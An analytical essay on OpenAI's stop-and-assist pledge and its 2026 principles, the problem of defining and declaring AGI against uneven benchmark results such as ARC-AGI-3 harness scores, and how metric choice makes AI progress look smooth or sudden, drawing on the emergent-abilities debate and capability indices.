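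The rankings are supposed to supply this step. In the best-known chatbot rankings, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and a formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64 percent. The ratings are good evidence of which chatbot people like better, but there is no rating at which a model becomes AGI. Some model has topped the list ever since such rankings began, including when nobody thought AGI was near.

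A ranking also covers only the models that companies have submitted, and mostly tests short conversations. A company could rank first because it had just released a model, while a competitor was testing a much better one internally. A narrow lead in a popularity ranking is very weak evidence about who will build AGI. Rankings based on long and difficult tasks would be more informative, although they too would show only which models are ahead, not how close any of them is to AGI. If there were already strong reasons to think that someone would build AGI within two years, a large and lasting lead on such tasks would be decent evidence about who would do it.

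The pledge also works badly when several rivals are close at once. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that one of three equally matched developers will build AGI within two years. If "success" means being first, each has a 30 percent chance, and the pledge applies to none of them even though AGI is very likely. If "success" means building AGI at all, each might have a 60 percent chance, and OpenAI could owe assistance to two competitors who are racing each other. Helping one would leave the other racing and might encourage it to take more risks to keep up.

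The pledge therefore works best when one careful project is far ahead, and worst in a close race, which is what OpenAI was worried about. Gradual progress makes a close race more likely, because competitors have time to copy each advance and stay near the leader. The March argument doesn't establish that OpenAI had to stop competing. But it was reasonable to ask OpenAI how it would tell when the pledge applied, since its chief executive was publicly predicting AGI within a few years.

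### The April 2026 principles

OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), on 26 April 2026, one day before it announced that its payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on technological progress. The statement does not include the stop-and-assist pledge. It lists five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The term AGI appears 12 times in the charter and twice in the new statement, which is longer.

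The new document describes AI progress as a series of steps. Altman writes that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it before working out what to do next. He presents this as an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems one after another and learning from how people use them. He calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment.

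Altman defends changing the principles in general terms, saying that the future is very unpredictable, so OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more. He adds that OpenAI has become far more influential in recent years, and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. But he doesn't mention the pledge or explain why it is missing, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

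His other views suggest a possible reason. He argues that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and that it would be much better for that power to be decentralised. In a blog post that month, quoted by Desmarais, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. Someone who believes this has a serious objection to stop-and-assist, because it would combine two of the strongest developers into one project. The 2018 charter was also meant to prevent an undue concentration of power, but at the time OpenAI seems to have been more worried about a race.

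The closest thing to a replacement is Altman's statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This suits gradual progress better than the old pledge did, because it can apply more than once, doesn't require anyone to forecast AGI, and makes sense when several developers are close together. But it commits OpenAI to much less. Altman states an expectation without saying who would decide that a problem was serious enough, and OpenAI would not have to stop competing or help anyone else win.

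heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) concludes that OpenAI has played down AGI as its holy grail and turned to issues for which people already criticise it, such as the concentration of power. That seems right about the principles, but OpenAI hasn't stopped using the term. In OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a plan from June 2026, one of the goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". An AGI that everyone owns is more like a product than an event, and it would be odd for a company to promise to stop competing when someone else is about to launch a product.

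### The charter in the restructuring agreements

OpenAI might have been free to let the pledge lapse if it hadn't restructured in October 2025. To restructure, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object, and each obtained commitments in return. The coalition Not For Private Gain reported at the time that a lawyer in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition said OpenAI had to adopt the charter and had thereby recommitted itself to stop-and-assist.

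The agreements are less clear than that. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's mission would include "using the principles" in the charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, uses a different verb. The company "will publish" the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (The PBC is the public benefit corporation, OpenAI's restructured company.)

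OpenAI could argue that it only has to keep the charter on its website, which it has done. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report itself lists the duty as publishing the charter and marks OpenAI as compliant, although it says elsewhere that the company must adopt the charter. California could reply that the rest of the sentence matters too. The attorney general agreed not to object in reliance on OpenAI's representations, including that the charter describes the principles the company will use. If OpenAI had privately abandoned one of those principles, that representation would be false. California's reading is probably the better one, because it is hard to see why the attorneys general would have bargained for the publication of a charter that OpenAI was free to ignore.

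Even so, the pledge has little protection. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting. Neither rule covers the OpenAI Charter. (The notice rule mentions a "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the company's certificate of incorporation.) The agreement identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address and has no copy attached, so the two sides could disagree about whether OpenAI may edit the page. Not For Private Gain concluded in 2025 that the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, which does not include it.

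Any dispute under the California agreement would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit are parties to it, so a rival hoping for OpenAI's assistance probably could not sue under it.

The mission may be a stronger legal basis for something like the pledge. It is in the certificate, and on safety and security issues the directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. If continuing to race a careful rival counts as a safety issue, the directors couldn't use lost profits as a reason to keep going. But they could still sincerely decide that humanity was better off with OpenAI in the race. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly what it thinks "safety and security" covers, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticizes.

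OpenAI now has two sets of principles. The charter, including the pledge, is still on its website, but OpenAI (2026) said in its June 2026 policy agenda that the five newer principles guide its work. In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI remained committed to stop-and-assist and what it had done to prepare. It suggested that OpenAI answer in its first annual report on progress toward its mission, which the California agreement requires. No such report seems to have appeared by early December, although the anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October 2026. The agreement calls for reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI may not consider itself late.

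On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. This doesn't withdraw the pledge, because a company can believe that and still intend to stop competing in one especially dangerous case. But in 2018 OpenAI had described competition near AGI mainly as a danger.

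## Deciding whether AGI has arrived when abilities are uneven

OpenAI didn't specify a test for AGI in its charter or in its contract with Microsoft. Researchers have proposed many, and an AI system can pass one and fail another because its abilities are uneven. Anyone who designs such a test has to decide which abilities count, which people to compare the AI with, and how to turn mixed results into a yes or no.

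### Four ways to define AGI

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement. Wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward affect which work counts as valuable.

The standard also changes over time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil that when AI takes over a task, the task gets cheaper and people switch to work that AI can't yet do. An AI could therefore outperform people at most of the valuable work of 2018 and still not meet the charter's definition years later, because employers would by then be paying people for other work.

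The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* by comparing AI with human performance in 2025. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The definition also limits running costs. It is far more demanding than the charter's "most", because a system that falls short in even one of these occupations doesn't qualify as AGI.

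*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and speed, each weighted at 10 percent. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as induction and associative memory. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests follow this model to some degree. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, but zero for storing long-term memories.

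The battery is useful because it shows which abilities an AI lacks. But psychologists developed the theory behind it by studying people, and in people these abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on abstract puzzles will usually cope with unfamiliar problems at work too. That inference is much weaker for an AI that may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. A "competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, but the paper leaves open which tasks to include and how many count as most. It rates the leading chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI".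 A contract that used this classification would have to name a level, because "AGI" alone would cover everything from those chatbots to superintelligence.

A list of tasks can be used to test for AGI without a theory of intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The pass mark lends this criticism some support, because three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Nobel, an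 Oscar or a Pulitzer, and an AI would have to complete at least one of those three to reach eight.

### Rules for combining scores

People who agree on an AI's score in every domain can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because there are several reasonable ways to combine the scores. Suppose a skilled person scores 100 in each domain, and an AI gains 20 points a year in maths, 15 in software and 10 in physical work.

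| | Today | In 8 months | In 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 130 | 143 | 250 |
| Software | 100 | 110 | 190 |
| Physical work | 40 | 47 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 100 | 180 |

If AGI means matching a skilled person in most domains, this AI is AGI today, since it does so in two of the three. If its average has to reach 100, AGI arrives in about eight months, because the average starts at 90 and gains 15 points a year. If it has to reach 100 in every domain, AGI is six years away. People using these different definitions would therefore disagree for six years about whether AGI has arrived, even if they all had full information and made no mistakes.

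An average can also hide a serious weakness. In eight months this AI would score less than half as much as a skilled person at physical work, but its surplus in maths would make up the difference. A test designer can prevent this by capping every score at 100, so that the average reaches 100 only when physical work does, in six years. The battery of ten abilities works this way. Each ability can contribute at most 10 percent, so a full score requires full marks in all ten. With capped scores, lowering the pass mark to 95 would let the hypothetical AI qualify sooner, after four and a half years, when its physical work reached 85.

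The list of domains matters as much as the rule. If someone splits physical work into driving, cooking and repairs, and the AI scores 40 at each, it matches skilled people in only two of five domains. It then fails the "most domains" test and, at the same rate of progress, won't pass for six years. If someone drops physical work from the list, as both the Forecasting Research Institute and Hendrycks and colleagues do, the AI passes even the "every domain" test today. Two companies that agree on a rule but leave the list of domains for later could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

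Anthropic used a version of the "most" rule in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's description of this AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Naming four disciplines is a sensible compromise between "most" and "every", because the AI may be weak in some other disciplines but must be strong in these four.

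None of these rules suits a commitment about danger very well, because an AI with one outstanding ability, such as breaking into computers, could do great harm while its average ability was still low.

### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that Brockman thought AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had predicted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the line might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, but that "somewhere in there" AI would cross most people's AGI threshold. This is also a "most" rule, but it counts people's opinions instead of domains.

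Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had already declared this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reported.

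The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal, examined both men's claims a week after the release. It compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, and the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The AGI Society concluded that there was no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some proposed components of general intelligence. The only evidence it could cite for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

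OpenAI reported very uneven scores for Astra. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level maths problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. It makes no sense to average these scores, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and 100 percent doesn't represent a skilled person's performance. A score of 41 percent on a hard benchmark might be well above what most people would get.

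The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's abilities. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and outside experts had not yet examined it. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The two models might count towards AGI together under the charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but Microsoft's 2019 contract would have required one of them to qualify alone.

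Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures count against calling Astra AGI only if the definition requires every ability rather than most.

Astra's results on economic work are a bigger problem for Brockman, because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI's evidence omitted one of its own benchmarks of economic work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Astra did better than its predecessor at long knowledge-work tasks, but worse by about the same margin on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. On the firm's overall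 index, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which therefore seems to have at least as good a claim to be AGI.

Forrester accuses the critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. The complaint seems fair, since Marcus had helped to develop the battery of ten abilities but answered Huang with his ten tasks, some of which are much harder. It applies to both sides, because everyone in the argument could choose a test after seeing the results. The parties to a contract can prevent that by agreeing on the test in advance.

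### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, would call a system AGI if it could learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

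The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

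Many reports compare the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

There are good reasons to prefer either score. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly regard some uses of outside search and very long inputs as workarounds that can hide a lack of real memory. But people don't lose their train of thought between moves, so it seems odd to require this of a machine. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains for Sol from preserving its reasoning and compressing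 its history. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system's memory is inside the model or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn and adapt. For a contract about what a company may sell, the higher score seems more relevant, because the company's customers can use the same features.

But if the surrounding software counts, someone other than the developer could bring about AGI. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, up from a score of 30.2 percent. If a contract had used this benchmark as its trigger, Nvidia could have met the condition without retraining the model and perhaps without Anthropic knowing.

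ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and called the result a major milestone. But ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

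By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97 percent or higher. ARC Prize intends to keep making new benchmarks as AI improves. That is sensible for research, but the parties to a contract would have to name one version of the benchmark and one harness, and accept the result even if the test later seemed too easy.

At the Astra briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the blog Tech Trenches. He could be vague because nobody had to make a decision based on his answer. Before April, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, which would have had to settle all these questions about tests and harnesses with billions of dollars at stake.

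### Forecasting questions that need one date

Forecasters have the same difficulty whenever a question needs a single date for AGI. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, deals with it by defining AGI as a single system that meets every condition on a short list.

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the easier of the site's two main AGI questions, which is about "weakly general" AI. The system must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs. It must score at least 90 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play. In October 2025, forecasters expected a system to meet all these criteria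 by October 2027.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that AI had reportedly met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the exam, and the question requires a single system to meet every condition. A newer model could very probably pass all three. Somebody would still have to run the tests, and a company gains little by showing that its best model can play the 1984 Atari game.

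Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has four conditions: a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, the assembly of a complicated model car from written instructions, 90 percent accuracy on a set of programming problems, and good results on exam questions in 57 subjects. For the exams, the system needs an average of 90 percent and at least 75 percent in every subject, so high scores in many subjects can't make up for a very low score in one. But *Are We Done with MMLU?*, a 2024 audit of those exam questions, found errors in more than half of the virology questions it examined, so a system that answered every virology question correctly might fail.

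The harder question was still open in early December 2026, and forecasters' estimate was 15 April 2030. The model car condition probably accounts for much of the delay, since AI can meet the other conditions at a computer. The estimate was more than three years earlier than the one from October 2025, which was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045.

The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its expert panel agrees that a system meets its definition. The median expert expects this by 2050. Much of the 20-year gap between the two forecasts may come from their different definitions rather than from disagreement about AI. Someone could consistently expect AI to pass the four tests by 2030 and to outperform top professionals in every desk job only by 2050.

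Metaculus can tolerate a somewhat arbitrary answer because a forecaster who loses on a technicality only loses points, but a company that lost a licence because of faulty virology questions would challenge the decision in court.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2025 that better tests wouldn't solve the problem. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and think each has a fatal flaw. If a definition is about AI's effects on the world, people can apply it only in retrospect, after AI has spread through the economy. If it is about a system's inner workings, such as whether the system truly understands cause and effect, researchers have great trouble checking whether a system meets it. If it is about behaviour, researchers can check with benchmarks, but developers can then train AI to do well on those benchmarks without making it useful.

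Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in AI Snake Oil that a declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". Businesses would still have to find out which products work for them. A government would gain little from having AGI a few months early, because the knowledge spreads quickly between countries and putting it to use is the harder task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks depend on both capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what people allow it to do. They think people can withhold power however capable AI becomes.

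The events of September 2026 fit their argument quite well. Brockman welcomed the AGI era, and no contract is known to have changed as a result. OpenAI did limit access to Astra's most advanced abilities, but it did so because of the cybersecurity risk. Still, "not actionable" is too strong for contracts. Until April 2026, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. People can attach consequences to almost any threshold if they agree on where it is, so the objection is really that AGI is a bad threshold to choose.

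In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out their current position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

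The best reply to them is that an AI developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt. A gain in capability could therefore have large effects at a few companies within months, even if hospitals and law firms took decades to adapt. Astra was the first OpenAI release for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising training. Siegler thinks this trend, if it accelerates, is arguably far more important than a declaration of AGI.

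Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that limited computing power and slow real-world data collection would still hold research back. That may be true, but developers can measure the pace of their own research, and a sharp acceleration would give governments and business partners good reason to act. So there may well be a milestone worth watching for, but it needn't be AGI, because an AI could take over most AI research while remaining poor at many other kinds of work.

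## How the choice of measure makes progress look smooth or sudden

Whether AI progress looks smooth or sudden depends partly on the measure and scale people choose. The same series of models can show gradual improvement on one chart and a sudden jump on another, and both charts can be accurate. The parties to a commitment therefore need to know how much of a jump comes from the AI and how much from the measure.

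### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an AI must get every one right. Each new version halves the error rate per step, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. A version that fails 20 percent of steps has about a 1 percent chance of completing the task (0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times).

| Error per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
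|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 1% |
| 10% | 18 | 12% |
| 5% | 19 | 36% |
| 2.5% | 19.5 | 60% |
| 1.25% | 19.75 | 78% |

Someone who tracks the error rate sees steady progress, with errors falling by half with each version. Someone who counts correct steps sees gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and may conclude that progress is stalling. Someone who counts completed tasks sees AI go from hopeless to fairly dependable in four versions. An earlier drop in errors from 40 percent to 20 percent would have raised the completion rate only from roughly zero to 1 percent, so this last person would hardly have noticed it.

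All three people are right, and which measure matters depends on what they want the AI for. An employer who plans to check every step cares about how many steps the AI gets right. One who wants to hand over the whole job cares about how many tasks it completes, so for them the sudden change is real even though the AI improved steadily.

The length of the task also affects when a threshold is crossed. To complete half of its 20-step tasks, the AI needs an error rate of about 3.4 percent per step, while for 100-step tasks it needs about 0.7 percent. If errors halve every year, it crosses the second threshold more than two years after the first, so the parties to a contract that refers only to "long tasks" could easily disagree about when its terms were met.

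Real AI systems don't follow this arithmetic exactly. They can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, and their errors tend to cluster in the same attempts, which leaves more attempts error-free. Both effects raise the completion rate, especially when the error rate is high, so the real curve is probably less steep than the one in the table.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at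 that size.

Experts also misjudged why models failed at some tasks. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same kind, later beat chance. This was worrying for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear after a long period in which models showed no sign of it.

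Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could partly explain the sudden jumps. On six of the tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell even among small models whose test scores stayed near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require long answers in which errors can build up.

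In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a much stronger case that the scoring made progress look sudden, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They scored the same GPT models' answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. Ability appeared suddenly when they required every digit to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted the number of mistakes.

They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models they tested got the whole answer right more often than chance. Short tests can easily miss such low success rates. An AI that completes 1.2 percent of tasks, like the first one in the table, has a 56 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 tasks.

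Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also covers multiple-choice questions. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 49 to 51 percent goes from no marks to full marks. When they rescored one family of models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a set of over 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact matching. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image systems, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

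That is strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring, but not that all of them did. Schaeffer and colleagues said that large models might still have emergent abilities. The result also depends on what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, criticises one formula Schaeffer's team used, which divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the formula gives 8.5, too low to count as emergent. But the first three scores double each time, so on that trend the fourth would be about 40 percent, and most people would call 90 a jump.

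Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares exam performance with how well a model predicts ordinary text. Performance began to improve only once prediction error fell below a certain point, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. This shows a bend in the curve, which is a weaker finding than a sudden jump from failure to mastery.

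The most useful advance since then has been to train the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers, varying only chance factors such as the random starting weights. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. The groups remained when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created them.

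But as the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success at four sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. A developer who trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the third size is a threshold. The second and third models really do differ, but there is no threshold between them, because the chance of success rises by the same 20 points at each step. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most did. They could average over hundreds of runs because their models were tiny. A company that can afford only one or two runs of its largest model can't do this, and may be surprised by the result.

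Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked five sizes of a public language model through training, with ten runs of each. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers transferred these attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. The timing was partly random, although larger models learned earlier on average.

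It is hard to know how far these findings apply to leading models. The largest GPT-3, from 2020, had over 400 times as many parameters as Baherwani and colleagues' largest model, and the tasks they studied were very narrow. Most valuable work draws on many skills. If an AI learns each skill suddenly but at a different time, and each one helps a little, its overall performance will rise fairly smoothly. If a job requires all the skills at once, the AI will become able to do it only when it learns the last one, which could look very sudden.

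*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that researchers still can't generally tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

Some jumps don't come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The difference between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 likewise came from the software around the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. A panel that had to decide whether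 a system was AGI could use the same checks.

### Scales with no natural unit

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because models eventually score close to 100 percent and it can no longer tell them apart. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability. The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out, is similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by a formula:

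expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, more on an easier one and less on a harder one. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

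The slope determines how sudden progress looks on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal estimated difficulty: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, which tests abstract puzzles. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of ECI on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Two observers following the same models on different benchmarks could therefore disagree about whether there had been a breakthrough.

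An ECI score means nothing by itself. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen any two numbers, and GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues first used. GPT-5's higher score therefore doesn't make it 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful, though, and according to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

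The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluator METR, uses a more natural unit: the time tasks take people. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and tests whether AI can do them. It then fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. This doesn't mean the AI can work for two hours, or that it takes two hours to finish those tasks.

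When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose four models score 130, 135, 140 and 145, and the first has a time horizon of one hour. The others would have horizons of two, four and eight hours. The same progress is a straight line on a chart of the ECI and an accelerating curve on a chart of hours. The last step, from four hours to eight, adds as many hours as all earlier AI progress combined.

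The time people need for a task may rise much faster than its difficulty. A student might need weeks to solve a problem that a professor solves in an hour, without being hundreds of times worse at mathematics. The accelerating time-horizon curve may therefore reflect how people cope with hard tasks more than how quickly AI is improving. That would explain why the curve can make one routine upgrade look, implausibly, as big an advance as everything from the first computers to the model before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends using the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

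But the straight line isn't obviously right either, and some people argue that general capability has no good vertical axis. On a good axis, each step would be the same increase in capability, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature. The ECI's equal steps come largely from its formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. If Epoch AI used another curve for all the benchmarks, the order of the models would probably change little, but the gaps between them would change. If each benchmark had its own curve, the scores might establish only the order of the models.

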